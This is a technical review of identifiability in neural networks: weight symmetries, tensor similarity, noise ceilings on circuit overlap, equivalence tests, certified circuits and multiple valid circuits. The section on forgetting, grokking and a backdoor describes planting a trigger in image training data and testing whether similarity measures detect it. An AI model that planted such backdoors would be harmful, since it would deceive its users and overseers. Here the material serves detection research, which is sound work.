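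*Affine Symmetries and Neural Network Identifiability* (Vlačić and Bölcskei, 2020) gives the general result. An *affine symmetry* is a set of stretched and shifted copies of the nonlinearity that add up to a constant, such as $\tanh(t)+\tanh(-t)=0$. Each symmetry gives a way to change a network without changing its function. These changes produce every equivalent network unless some network with no internal symmetries outputs zero everywhere. No such network exists for tanh, so the symmetries account for every equivalence between tanh networks of any feed-forward architecture, including sparse ones and ones with skip connections.

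If two tanh networks compute exactly the same function on every real-valued input, these recipes relate their weights, so the networks can't be running two very different algorithms. Vlačić and Bölcskei note that knowing the function on only part of its domain can only add alternatives. A language model receives only a fixed list of token vectors, so two models could agree on every possible text and still have unrelated weights.

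### Hidden symmetries in ReLU networks

ReLU networks are less well behaved, because a unit that outputs zero can hide other weights. Consider

$$\text{ReLU}\big(-x+w\,\text{ReLU}(x-1)\big).$$

The inner unit is active only when $x>1$. If $w\le1$, the outer unit is active only when $x<0$, so the two are never active together and every such $w$ gives the same function. An analyst comparing the weights of a network with $w=-5$ and one with $w=1$ would see a difference, even though the connection doesn't affect the output of either.

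Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023), in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*, call a symmetry *hidden* if it doesn't come from reordering and rescaling units. Besides pairs of units that are never active together, the sources they describe are units that never activate, later units that erase distinctions made by earlier ones, and layers whose activations lie in a lower-dimensional subspace. They prove that if no layer is narrower than the input, the set of weight settings without hidden symmetries has positive volume. But the set with hidden symmetries also has positive volume, so we can't dismiss them as rare coincidences.

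To estimate how common hidden symmetries are, Grigsby and colleagues measured the *functional dimension* of randomly initialised networks, which is roughly the number of independent ways that small changes to the weights can change the function. When this dimension is as large as possible, hidden symmetries are probably absent. It reached its maximum in 25%, 48% and 66% of 4-layer networks of width 5, 10 and 15, but in only 1%, 3% and 5% of 6-layer networks of the same widths. The method can underestimate the dimension, so the true shares may be higher. The networks were also tiny and untrained. Still, the decline with depth is discouraging for anyone hoping to match the weights of two deep ReLU networks unit by unit.

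Direct connections between distant layers also let different weights compute the same function, because $\text{ReLU}(z)=z+\text{ReLU}(-z)$. If a network has an adjustable linear path around its hidden layer, we can flip the sign of a unit's incoming weights and make up the difference on that path. Bagherian, Gornet and colleagues (2021), in *Fine-Grained System Identification of Nonlinear Neural Circuits*, avoid this by assuming that the first layer's weights are never negative, which is reasonable for the retinal cells they study. With that assumption and two milder ones, they prove that the function determines the weights up to order and scale. In simulations, they recovered most of the structure with sign constraints and failed without them.

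The most recent ReLU result is in *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar, 2026). For generic weights in three-layer networks with a bottleneck, the paper describes every equivalent set of weights and gives a polynomial-time test of whether two networks compute the same function. It also constructs networks that have hidden symmetries even though no pair of consecutive layers has any. Matching two circuits one layer at a time can therefore miss an equivalence that appears only when the layers are considered together.

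Polynomial nonlinearities seem easier to analyze. *Linear Independence of Polynomial Compositions and Identifiability of Deep Neural Networks* (Kohn, Marchetti and colleagues, 2026) settles the question for shallow polynomial networks. For deep ones, it proves some cases and shows that the rest would follow from a conjecture about polynomials.

### Tensor similarity

These theorems mostly give yes-or-no answers, but we usually want to know how similar two networks are. Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, propose three requirements for such a measure:

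- It should depend on the model and not on a dataset.
- It shouldn't change when the weights change but the function doesn't.
- It should be cheap enough to compute for large networks.

Comparing outputs on sample inputs fails the first criterion, and the cosine similarity between two lists of weights fails the second. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues believe no practical measure meets all three for today's networks, so they change the network. Their measure, *tensor similarity*, works for models that compute polynomials.

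The basic component is a *bilinear layer*, which multiplies pairs of linear functions instead of applying a nonlinearity to one:

$$\mathcal{A}(x)=D\big((L\tilde x)\odot(R\tilde x)\big).$$

$L$, $R$ and $D$ are weight matrices, $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and $\tilde x=(1,x)$ is the input with a 1 added so that the layer can also produce constant and linear terms. Each output is a quadratic polynomial. If we multiply everything out, the coefficient of $\tilde x_i\tilde x_j$ in output $k$ is

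$$A_{kij}=\sum_h D_{kh}L_{hi}R_{hj}.$$

These numbers form the layer's *weight tensor*, a three-dimensional table. The order and scale of the hidden units don't affect it, but it has separate entries for $\tilde x_i\tilde x_j$ and $\tilde x_j\tilde x_i$, which are the same product. *Symmetrisation* replaces $A_{kij}$ and $A_{kji}$ with their average, which removes this difference.

As an example, take two layers with one hidden unit that compute $x_1x_2$, leaving out the added 1. The first has $L=(1,0)$ and $R=(0,1)$, and the second swaps them. $D$ is 1 in both. Written as lists, their $L$ and $R$ weights are (1, 0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1, 0), which have a cosine similarity of 0. Their weight tensors also have a cosine similarity of 0 until we symmetrise them:

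$$\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}\ \text{and}\ \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix}\ \text{both become}\ \begin{pmatrix}0&½\\½&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The tensor similarity is therefore 1, as it should be for two layers that compute the same function.

The same idea works for polynomials of any degree, because each polynomial corresponds to exactly one symmetric tensor. Tensor similarity is the cosine between the two tensors,

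$$\text{sim}(A,B)=\frac{\langle A\,|\,M\,|\,B\rangle}{\|A\|_M\,\|B\|_M},$$

where $M$ symmetrises them and decides how much each kind of disagreement counts. A cosine is 1 only when two vectors point in the same direction, which gives the central guarantee:

$$\text{sim}(A,B)=1\iff \mathcal{A}=\lambda\mathcal{B}\ \text{for some}\ \lambda>0.$$

The positive factor can change a model's output probabilities. If one model gives two tokens logits of 2 and 0 and another gives them 4 and 0, the first token's probability is 0.88 in one model and 0.98 in the other. Two models still have a tensor similarity of 1 when one's logits are always double the other's.

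For $M$, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues use the *Gaussian metric*, which makes $\langle A\,|\,M\,|\,B\rangle$ equal to the average of $\mathcal{A}(x)\cdot\mathcal{B}(x)$ when the entries of $x$ are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. A formula gives this average exactly from the weights, without sampling. For example, $x_1^2$ and $x_2^2$ have a plain symmetrised cosine of 0 because they share no terms. Under the Gaussian metric, their cosine is 1/3, since $\mathbb{E}[x_1^2x_2^2]=1$ and $\mathbb{E}[x_1^4]=3$. It is positive because neither output is ever negative. Under either metric, a score of 1 means that the functions agree up to a positive factor, and only the scores below 1 differ. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues therefore can't be right that the Gaussian metric gives a stricter equivalence relation than plain symmetrisation.

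Tensor similarity therefore needs no dataset, but it assumes a distribution, and a high average can hide a large disagreement on some inputs. The functions $10x_1x_2$ and $10x_1x_2+x_3x_4$ have a tensor similarity of 0.995, but on the input (1, 1, 10, 10), the first gives 10 and the second gives 110. A score of exactly 1 rules out a backdoor, but 0.995 doesn't, and two separately trained networks will never score exactly 1.

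### Forgetting, grokking and a backdoor

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues first trained a model with one bilinear layer on SVHN, a dataset of house-number digits from street photographs. They began with digits 0 to 4 and added one digit at a time. After adding 9, they continued training on all ten digits as a control, then removed 9 from the training data, and finally put it back. Models often lose a skill when training no longer includes it, which researchers call *catastrophic forgetting*.

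Tensor similarity separated the training stages that included the digit 9 from those that didn't. The separation was clearest in the part of the tensor that produces the score for 9, called a *slice*. In that slice, the model that had learned 9 and was then trained without it resembled the models that had never seen a 9, and had almost nothing in common with those trained on all ten digits. The cosine similarity of the weights and a standard comparison of the outputs showed the change much more weakly.

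Most of these comparisons are between checkpoints of one training run, where hidden units are unlikely to change places. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues ran a more demanding test using a second model with a different random seed. They calculated the change in its weight tensor from before to after it learned 9, and compared that change with the first model's checkpoints. The similarity fell when they removed 9 and recovered when they put it back, so the measure can detect a corresponding change in a separately trained network.

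The second experiment trained one bilinear layer to add two numbers modulo 113. The model fitted its training examples almost at once but gave correct answers to new ones only much later, a pattern called *grokking*. Under tensor similarity, the checkpoints fell into three groups, corresponding to the initial weights, memorisation and the final solution. The measure also showed that the model kept changing after its accuracy on new examples reached 100%. The frequencies in the model's embeddings settled only near the end of training.

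For the backdoor, they put a small black diamond in the corner of 10% of the SVHN training images and relabelled those images as 9. The trigger worked 96% of the time, while accuracy on clean test images was still 81%. They measured how well each method separated checkpoints from before and after the attack by the average similarity within each group minus the average similarity between the groups:

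| What they compared | Separation |
|---|---|
| Outputs on clean images | 0.09 |
| Cosine similarity of the weights | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity, slice for the digit 9 | 0.43 |
| Outputs on images with the trigger | 0.62 |

Tensor similarity beat the other two measures that don't require knowing the trigger, and the slice pointed to the right digit. But ordinary training also changes a model, so 0.24 would be easier to interpret alongside the separation after equally long training on clean images. An auditor would also need a clean version of the model for comparison. This model is an easy case, because a single bilinear layer computes a quadratic polynomial, which can't change sharply for one rare pattern and stay the same everywhere else.

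Only the last of the four experiments used a language model. The model had two attention layers, no MLPs and 2.9 million parameters, and was trained on about 3.9 billion tokens. Across 101 checkpoints, tensor similarity found several distinct phases with sharp transitions, while the other measures mostly distinguished the earliest checkpoints from the rest. The model's score on short word sequences also kept changing for most of training, which suggests that at least some of the phases are real. But nobody knows what mechanisms the model used in each phase, so this is weaker evidence than the forgetting experiment.

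In a separate check, they trained small bilinear models to find the second-largest of four numbers, using nine input distributions and five random seeds. The correlation between tensor similarity and the similarity of the models' outputs was above 0.9 for eight distributions. It fell to 0.61 for the ninth, in which the last number was always −10, so it was almost never the answer. Many of the weights then had no effect on the outputs but still counted towards tensor similarity. Because tensor similarity ignores the data, two models that agree on every input they will ever receive can still get a low score if they differ on inputs that never occur.

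### One function, several algorithms

There are two ways to compute $x_1x_2$ with a bilinear layer. One hidden unit can multiply the numbers directly, or two units can compute squares and combine them:

$$x_1x_2=\tfrac14(x_1+x_2)^2-\tfrac14(x_1-x_2)^2.$$

The two layers have a tensor similarity of 1, but an interchange intervention distinguishes them. The second layer computes ab as (a + b)²/4 − (a − b)²/4. If we run it on (1, 2) and replace the square of the sum with its value on (3, 5), the output is 16 − 0.25 = 15.75. An algorithm that multiplies the numbers directly has no intermediate step that would produce this.

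This result fits the definition used by Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues, who count two models as equivalent when their functions agree up to a positive factor. It is also the right result for someone checking whether a compressed copy of a model has any new behaviour. But it conflicts with causal criteria, because the two layers respond differently when we change an intermediate value. The paper describes tensor similarity as verifying that two sub-networks "execute identical internal logic", which is more than the guarantee supports.

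For deeper networks, the measure isn't purely about the function either. Symmetrising the tensor of a whole deep network would be too expensive, so Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues symmetrise each layer separately and combine the results from the input upwards. A score of 1 still implies the same function, but the same function no longer implies a score of 1. Consider three two-layer networks that all compute $x_1x_2x_3x_4$:

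| Network | First layer | Second layer | Score against A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $u=x_1x_2,\ v=x_3x_4$ | $uv$ | 1 |
| B | $p=x_1x_3,\ q=x_2x_4$ | $pq$ | 0 |
| C | $s=u+v,\ d=u-v$ | $(s^2-d^2)/4$ | 1 |

A and B score 0 because their first layers have no products in common, so the recursion has nothing to compare in the second layer. This breaks the guarantee, but a defender of causal criteria may like the outcome. A and B compute different intermediate products, while a linear alignment map can recover $u$ and $v$ from C's first layer. In this example, the layer-by-layer score groups the networks as interchange interventions with linear maps on the first layer would.

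### From polynomial networks to standard transformers

Tensor similarity can't be applied directly to standard transformers, because it requires a model that computes polynomials, and their MLPs, attention softmax and layer normalisation aren't polynomial. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues cite evidence that bilinear transformers perform about as well as ordinary ones, so developers could train polynomial models instead, though this wouldn't help with the models people already use.

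Another option is to approximate a standard transformer with a polynomial one and compare the approximations. But researchers would probably fit the approximation to sample data, so it could be wrong on exactly the inputs that the sample omits, which comparing weights was meant to cover. A convincing test would start with a standard transformer and make three copies: one with its units reordered and rescaled, one with a planted backdoor, and one with as much additional training as the backdoored copy, but on clean data. Researchers who didn't know the trigger would then build a polynomial approximation of each model, including the original. The reordered copy should score close to 1 against the original, and the backdoored copy should score clearly lower than the copy trained on clean data. If the backdoored copy scored no lower, the approximation would have lost the backdoor.

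## What noise does to a claim of equivalence

Researchers who compare standard transformers mostly still extract circuits from a sample of inputs. If they extract the circuit for one task from two different samples, they usually get two different sets of edges. Low overlap between the circuits for two tasks may therefore come from the extraction and not from the model.

### The overlap of a circuit with itself

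Suppose a task has one true circuit, and each extraction finds each of its edges independently with probability 0.8 and adds no false ones. Two extractions both find a given edge with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and at least one of them finds it with probability 1 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.96. The expected Jaccard overlap between the two extractions is about 0.64/0.96, or 0.67, even though the true circuit is the same both times.

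False edges lower the overlap further. Suppose the true circuit has 1,000 of GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges, and each extraction also picks up a random 0.5% of the others, or about 157 edges. The two sets of false edges share about one edge, so the overlap falls to about 641/1,274, or 0.50.

Repeated extraction under fixed conditions therefore sets a ceiling on measured overlap, and we have to judge any difference between two tasks against that ceiling. Suppose two circuits of equal size actually share 90% of their edges, for an overlap of 0.82. With a detection rate of 0.8 and no false edges, the measured overlap is about 0.56. Most of the shortfall from 1 comes from missed edges, because even two extractions of the same circuit would overlap by only about 0.67.

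We can't work out the ceiling from the average detection rate alone. If half the edges always turn up and the other half turn up 60% of the time, the average is still 0.8 but the ceiling is 0.74. Researchers have to measure the ceiling by repeating the extraction on new samples of the same size. Repeating it on the same inputs won't help, because most discovery methods are deterministic and would return the same circuit.

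### The sample of inputs

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat circuit discovery as an estimation problem, in which researchers use a finite sample of inputs to estimate each edge's average effect over all the inputs a task could contain. For IOI and year comparison in GPT-2 small, they ablated every edge on every input and found that an edge's effect varied a lot across inputs, with a standard deviation often about half the mean.

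Averaging over 100 inputs divides the standard deviation by ten, so this variation alone doesn't make the average unreliable. Much of the disagreement between extractions comes from edges whose true mean is close to the cutoff. Suppose an edge's standard deviation equals its true mean, and a researcher averages over 100 inputs. If the true mean is twice the cutoff, the researcher will practically always keep the edge. If it is only 5% above the cutoff, the estimate falls below the cutoff about a third of the time, and two extractions disagree about the edge 43% of the time.

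To measure the effect on whole circuits, Méloux and colleagues made 100 new datasets for each task by drawing inputs from the original one with replacement, a procedure called *bootstrapping*. They ran EAP-IG on each dataset and compared the resulting circuits in pairs. The average overlaps were:

| Model | IOI | Year comparison | Subject–verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.67 | not reported | 1.00 |
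| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.66 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.69 |

The overall average was 0.56. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable, and only one of the eight values reaches it.

However, many of the Llama circuits reproduced the full model poorly. On IOI they gave a different answer from the model for about two-thirds of the inputs, and on subject–verb agreement for at least three-quarters. Some were also tiny, with 3 to 12 edges in the Instruct model's IOI circuits in a separate comparison of extraction settings. Two seven-edge circuits that differ in a single edge have an overlap of only 0.75. The GPT-2 small result on IOI is more informative, because those circuits disagreed with the model on only 11% of inputs. Their average overlap was 0.67, the same as in the example with a detection rate of 0.8.

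Overlap was higher when they generated new datasets (0.79) or paraphrased the prompts (0.80), which they take as a sign that the general mechanism is fairly robust to changes in the prompts. But a new dataset should contain at least as much sampling noise as a resampled old one, so it's odd that the circuits overlapped more. For Llama-3.2-1B on IOI, the circuits also disagreed with the model on 66% of inputs under bootstrapping but only 15% with new datasets. The two experiments probably differed in something besides the sampling method.

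Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, measured the same ceiling for vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and process them much as a language model processes tokens. They adapted ACDC to photographs by using an altered input in which the object is cut out and the gap is filled in to match the background, so an edge that carries only background information drops out of the circuit. For each class of object, they extracted 20 circuits, each from a different sample of 128 images. Circuits for the same class had overlaps of 0.6 to 0.8, and 34.5% of the edges appeared in at least 90% of the runs. Edges leaving attention heads were the least stable.

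The overlap rose steadily as Żukowska and colleagues increased the sample from 8 images to 128, so a ceiling measured with one sample size doesn't apply to another. They attribute the remaining differences to real redundancy in the model, where several partly overlapping subgraphs can do the same job. Redundancy may explain some of the differences, but the rise with sample size suggests that sampling noise also contributes.

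They also compared circuits for the same class with circuits for different classes, which is how a ceiling should be used. Circuits for the same class were distinctly more alike, and the circuits for two corgi breeds shared more edges with each other than with those for revolvers. However, the pruning threshold varied between some classes, which could lower the overlap between classes without affecting the overlap within a class.

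### Ablation and metric

A larger sample reduces sampling noise, but it doesn't help when two researchers use different ablations. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, retested the published IOI circuit, which recovered 87% of the full model's logit difference in the original study. Wang and colleagues had ablated whole heads, used mean values, and taken account of the token positions at which each head matters. Miller and colleagues changed these choices:

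- Ablating edges instead of heads raised the score substantially. With the specified token positions, the median was well over 100%.
- Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, though the difference was statistically significant only for heads.
- Ablating at every token position, instead of only the specified ones, lowered the score.
- Computing the means from a larger set of prompts raised it.

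Some combinations gave scores below 0%, which means the circuit ranked the wrong name above the right one. The edge-level test with specified positions best matches Wang and colleagues' claim about the circuit, so its score of over 100% is a concern.

A circuit's score even depends on whether we average before or after computing percentages. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 1.5. If we average the logit differences first, the circuit recovers 2.25/2.5, or 90%. If we compute a percentage for each prompt first (75% and 150%), the average is 112.5%. The per-prompt percentages become enormous when the model's own logit difference is close to zero, and Miller and colleagues found outliers in the tens of thousands of per cent. The scores were widely spread even without these outliers, so the circuit matches the model on average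 but not on many individual prompts.

Other published circuits were just as sensitive. One is supposed to explain how Pythia-2.8b recalls which of three sports an athlete plays. When Miller and colleagues mean-ablated the whole model, it got about a third of the answers right, the rate expected from guessing. With resample ablation, which used values from an athlete in a different sport, accuracy fell to 0% for both the fully ablated model and the circuit.

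The most useful result from Miller and colleagues concerns the compiled transformers on which ACDC did poorly with resample ablation. One of these models computes the share of tokens so far that are the letter x. One of its edges carries only token positions, which are the same for every input, so the circuit needs this edge under zero ablation but not under resample ablation. Each version of the circuit is correct for its type of ablation, but Conmy and colleagues had scored ACDC against the zero-ablation version. When Miller and colleagues scored it against the resample-ablation version, ACDC recovered the circuit perfectly, as did two other discovery methods.

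The choice of metric can have the same effect. A head that raises the logits of "Mary" and "John" equally doesn't change the difference between them, so pruning by logit difference removes it. But if that head is what makes the model expect a name, removing it changes the KL divergence. One researcher pruning by logit difference and another pruning by KL divergence can therefore get different circuits from the same model, even without random error.

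### Cutoffs and approximate scores

If two researchers use the same ranking of edges, but one keeps the top 300 and the other keeps the top 600, their circuits have an overlap of only 0.5.

Approximate scores make borderline edges more likely to move in or out of the circuit. The standard deviation of an edge's EAP score across inputs often exceeded its mean, while for exact ablation it was about half the mean. The choice of approximation can also change the circuit extracted from the same data. Méloux and colleagues extracted circuits from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with seven combinations of scoring method, ablation and averaging, and compared each circuit with the most typical of the seven. For year comparison, the typical circuit had 28 edges and another had 10, and they shared only three, a Jaccard index of 0.09. Both disagreed with the full model on about 20% of inputs, so we can't choose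 between them based on faithfulness.

Méloux and colleagues also varied many settings at once when finding circuits for the year-comparison task in GPT-2 small, which gave 330 circuits. Only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges appeared in any of them, so the methods consistently excluded nearly all edges as unimportant. The results were much less consistent for the remaining edges, only seven of which appeared in more than 80% of the circuits.

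These choices need different treatment from sampling noise. We can estimate the effect of sampling by repeating the extraction, but averaging over zero, mean and resample ablation would mix answers to different questions. Researchers should keep such choices the same across the circuits they compare and when they measure the ceiling.

### From "no difference" to equivalence

With a ceiling in hand, we can ask whether circuits from two tasks, $A$ and $B$, overlap less than repeated circuits from the same task. Write $J_{AA}$ for the expected overlap between two extractions for $A$, $J_{BB}$ for the same quantity for $B$, and $J_{AB}$ for the expected overlap between one extraction for each. The drop in overlap is

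$$\Delta=\tfrac12(J_{AA}+J_{BB})-J_{AB}.$$

Suppose a researcher estimates a drop of 0.05 with a standard error of 0.05. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.05 to 0.15. It contains zero, so the difference isn't significant, but the data are also compatible with a drop of 0.15, which may be large enough to matter. If "no significant difference" counted as equivalence, a smaller or noisier study would be more likely to find it, because its interval would be wider.

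In an *equivalence test*, the researcher states a margin $\delta$ in advance, the smallest drop that would matter. The test assumes that the true drop is at least that large, and the circuits count as equivalent only if the data rule this out. With a margin of 0.10, the study above fails because its one-sided 95% upper limit is 0.13. With four times as much independent data and the same estimated drop, the standard error would be 0.025 and the upper limit 0.09, so the circuits would pass. The ordinary 95% interval would then run from 0.001 to 0.099, so the difference would also be statistically significant. The two results are consistent because a drop can be greater than zero and still smaller than the margin.

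Three details can spoil such a test:

- **Pairs aren't independent.** Twenty circuits give 190 pairs but only 20 independent extractions, so a standard error based on 190 observations is too small.
- **A low ceiling makes the test too easy.** If repeated circuits overlap by only 0.08, the drop can't exceed 0.08, and every comparison passes at a margin of 0.10. The researcher also has to require a minimum ceiling.
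- **Unequal noise can look like a difference.** If extraction finds 90% of the edges on one task and 50% on the other, identical circuits have ceilings of 0.82 and 0.33 but an overlap of 0.47 with each other. This gives a drop of about 0.10 with no real difference.

One of the three strict tests by Shi and colleagues uses a standard test of independence. Such tests assume independence until the data contradict it, so a circuit can pass simply because the sample is small. The failures of the IOI and year-comparison circuits are therefore stronger evidence than the partial passes of the other discovered circuits. Méloux and colleagues point out that the three tests evaluate a fixed circuit, so they don't measure how much the circuit would change if researchers extracted it again.

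### Certified circuits

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, try to build stability into the extraction. Their procedure works with any discovery method:

1. Delete each input from the dataset with probability $p$.
2. Run the discovery method on the inputs that remain.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times and count how often each edge appears.
4. Certify an edge as *in* if it appears in more than a share $\tau$ of the runs, and as *out* if it is absent from more than that share, allowing for the error in estimating these shares. Otherwise, *abstain*.

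The certified circuit contains only the edges certified as in. The central theorem states that, with 99.9% confidence, no certified decision changes if someone inserts, deletes or replaces up to $r$ inputs in the dataset, where

$$r=\left\lfloor\frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p}\right\rfloor.$$

Changing $r$ inputs can only affect runs that keep at least one of them. A run deletes all $r$ with probability $p^r$, so the change can move an edge's share of the runs by at most $1-p^r$. An edge that started above $\tau$ keeps a majority as long as $\tau-(1-p^r)\ge½$, which rearranges to the formula. For image classifiers, Anani and colleagues use $p=0.6$ and $\tau=0.95$. One change can lower a share of 0.95 to 0.55 at worst, but two could lower it to 0.31, so $r=1$.

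This argument proves less than the theorem claims, because it shows that a certified edge keeps its majority but not that its share stays above $\tau$. Suppose a discovery method selects a certain edge unless the sample contains one odd input. Without that input, the edge appears in every run, so the procedure certifies it. If we replace one input with the odd one, 40% of the runs include it and the edge's share falls to 0.6. That is still a majority but below 0.95, so the procedure abstains and the edge leaves the circuit. The proof does guarantee that no edge switches from certified in to certified out, or the reverse. It does not cover edges on which the procedure abstained, or changes to the ablation, the metric, the cutoff or the discovery method.

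The largest guarantees, which are for language tasks, have a further problem. Anani and colleagues report radii of 42 to 59 changes for datasets of 100 prompts, using $p=0.99$, so a run keeps one prompt on average and 37% of runs should keep none. An edge can then appear in more than 85% of the runs only if the method also selects it from an empty sample. If the software avoids empty samples, the formula no longer applies. The radii of 8 and 9 for IOI don't have this problem because they use $p=0.95$, which leaves about five prompts per run.

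Certified circuits were smaller than those of the underlying discovery methods and at least as accurate:

| Model and test | Accuracy: ordinary | Accuracy: certified | Size: ordinary | Size: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101, ImageNet | 83% | 95% | 70% | 34% |
| ResNet-101, ImageNet-A | 60% | 94% | 40% | 34% |
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 100% | 100% | 30% | 13% |
| GPT-2 small, year comparison | 100% | 100% | 4% | 1% |

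Size is the share of candidate components that the circuit keeps. These components are channels in ResNet-101 (an image classifier) and edges in GPT-2 small. The reduction in size is a real advantage, but the image accuracies are misleading, because Anani and colleagues test the circuit for each class only on images of that class. A crocodile circuit that labelled every image "crocodile" would score 100%. The full model gets only 7% right on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen to fool classifiers, so a circuit that gets 94% right isn't reproducing the model's behaviour.

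They also ran the procedure 40 times for each of 100 image classes, and the certified circuits had an average overlap of 0.97. All 40 runs used the same images and differed only in the random deletions, so the high overlap shows that 1,000 repetitions are enough to make the vote stable. The 0.97 isn't comparable with the 0.56 that Méloux and colleagues found or the 0.6 to 0.8 for vision transformers, because the inputs changed in those comparisons.

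The option to abstain is still useful for comparing circuits. If an edge is certified in for one task and out for another, with the same settings, that is good evidence that the extracted circuits really differ at that edge. If the procedure abstains on either task, the edge is not evidence either way. An ordinary overlap score treats both cases as disagreements.

### What to fix in advance

A noise-tolerant definition could be that two circuits are equivalent if $\Delta<\delta$ and both $J_{AA}$ and $J_{BB}$ are above a stated minimum. These quantities have no fixed value until the researcher specifies four things, and a researcher who specifies them after seeing the results could get almost any answer.

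- **Task.** This means the distribution of inputs and not just a name such as "IOI", because faithfulness differs even between the two orders in which the names can appear. The number of inputs per extraction also belongs here, since it affects the ceiling.
- **Ablation.** The researcher has to specify the stand-in values, where they come from, and whether they replace the outputs of nodes or the values on single edges. These choices determine whether constant information, such as token positions, counts as part of the task.
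- **Metric.** One metric scores the edges and another compares the circuits, and both need a stated order of averaging. The scoring method and the cutoff have to be the same on both sides.
- **Margin.** No statistical procedure can supply $\delta$, because it depends on the cost of being wrong. Someone who wants to predict which tasks a change to the model will affect may accept a drop of 0.10. Someone who wants to disable a behaviour may not, since one missed edge can be enough to keep it going. Whatever its size, a margin above zero means that the relation isn't transitive, so researchers have to test each pair of circuits directly.

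## Does a behaviour have one circuit or many?

A noise ceiling measures how consistent an extraction method's results are, but the method could return the same circuit every time and still miss others. If a model contains several circuits for one behaviour, two careful researchers could extract different ones. Statisticians call a model *identifiable* if the data determine a single set of parameters. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) apply the term to explanations of networks and ask whether only one explanation ever meets the usual criteria.

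### Checking every circuit in a small network

Researchers trained a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. The network had only 18 connections, so they could test every circuit with the rest of the network removed. 85 circuits gave the right answer on every input.

They then interpreted each circuit by assigning a logic gate to every neuron, in any way that fitted its activations. The 85 circuits had an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total. They also started from two formulas for XOR and looked for neurons that matched them perfectly under interchange interventions. They found 159 such alignments, including some for each formula. Another network trained on the same task had 59 perfect circuits with 114,230 interpretations, and they could align 4 of 56 possible formulas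 with it.

Many of these explanations barely differ. Méloux and colleagues list all 24 interpretations of one circuit. In the first two, the output neuron reads two neurons $p$ and $q$, computing "not $p$" in one interpretation and "$q$ and not $p$" in the other. These disagree only when $p$ and $q$ are both 0, which never happens on the four possible inputs. An interchange intervention could create that state by taking $p$ from the input (0, 1) and $q$ from (1, 1), and the network's output would then rule out one of the two.

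Other duplicates arise because every variable has to be binary. One hidden neuron counts as NAND with a low cutoff and as NOR with a higher one, so its activation must fall as the number of 1s in the input rises. A single variable with three values would replace these two descriptions. The four formulas also reduce to two if we can swap the labels 0 and 1. Swapping turns "(A or B) and not (A and B)" into "not ((A and B) or not (A or B))", and both align with the same neurons.

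The 85 circuits are harder to dismiss, and the problem gets worse in wider networks. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of alignments rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one alignment. The abstract of *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* reports a similar effect of width in small networks, and only a weak link between uniqueness and training methods that encourage sparsity.

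Other changes to the training had mixed effects:

- **More tasks.** Networks that learned several gates at once had fewer explanations, up to about four gates. This gives some hope for language models, which have to fit many skills into the same weights.
- **Noisy inputs.** Adding noise during training cut the average number of perfect circuits from 52 to 29, but raised the number of interpretations per circuit from about 2,300 to 16,400. The number of algorithms that could be aligned hardly changed.
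- **Longer training.** Training to a very low loss modestly reduced the number of algorithms, and didn't reduce the number of circuits.

Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s. They couldn't enumerate all its circuits, but they found 3,209 working ones in its last few layers alone. Joining any of these to the complete earlier layers gives a working circuit for the whole network, so the whole network has at least 3,209. These circuits may be quite similar, though, because they all share the same large first half.

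### Twenty circuits for one task

Language models are too big for enumeration. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen and colleagues instead search for circuits that are as different as possible. They start from DiscoGP, a method that gives each edge $e$ an adjustable score $l_e$ and trains the scores by gradient descent. The training rewards masks (sets of edges to keep) that work as standalone circuits, have few edges, and break the task when removed. After finding one circuit $R$, they add a penalty for reusing its edges:

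$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{overlap}}(R)=\frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e\in R}\sigma(l_e).$$

Here $\sigma$ maps each score to a value between 0 and 1, so the penalty is large when the new mask keeps many of the old edges.

On IOI in GPT-2 small, this produced circuits $A$ and $B$, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges. Both predicted the right name on every prompt, but they shared only 96 edges, an overlap of 4.1%. On the eight other test sets, which cover grammar and Python documentation, the pairs overlapped by 5% to 11%, and each circuit was at least 91% accurate. Chen and colleagues conclude that a behaviour generally has many valid circuits and no single privileged one.

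They also ran the IOI search 20 times with the penalty and 20 times without it:

| | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average edges per circuit | 987 | 929 |
| Average accuracy | 99.95% | 99.6% |
| Overlap of the first two circuits | 18.5% | 12.9% |
| Edges in at least one circuit | 6,560 | 7,382 |
| Edges in all 20 circuits | 20 | 11 |

The 4.1% pair is therefore an extreme case, and the penalty didn't always push the overlap nearly that low. The last row is also weaker evidence against a single circuit than it looks. If a task had one true circuit of 1,000 edges and each run found a random 80% of them, 20 runs would share about 12 edges on average, since $0.8^{20}\approx0.0115$. The low overlap between pairs is better evidence, because two runs in that example would overlap by about 67%.

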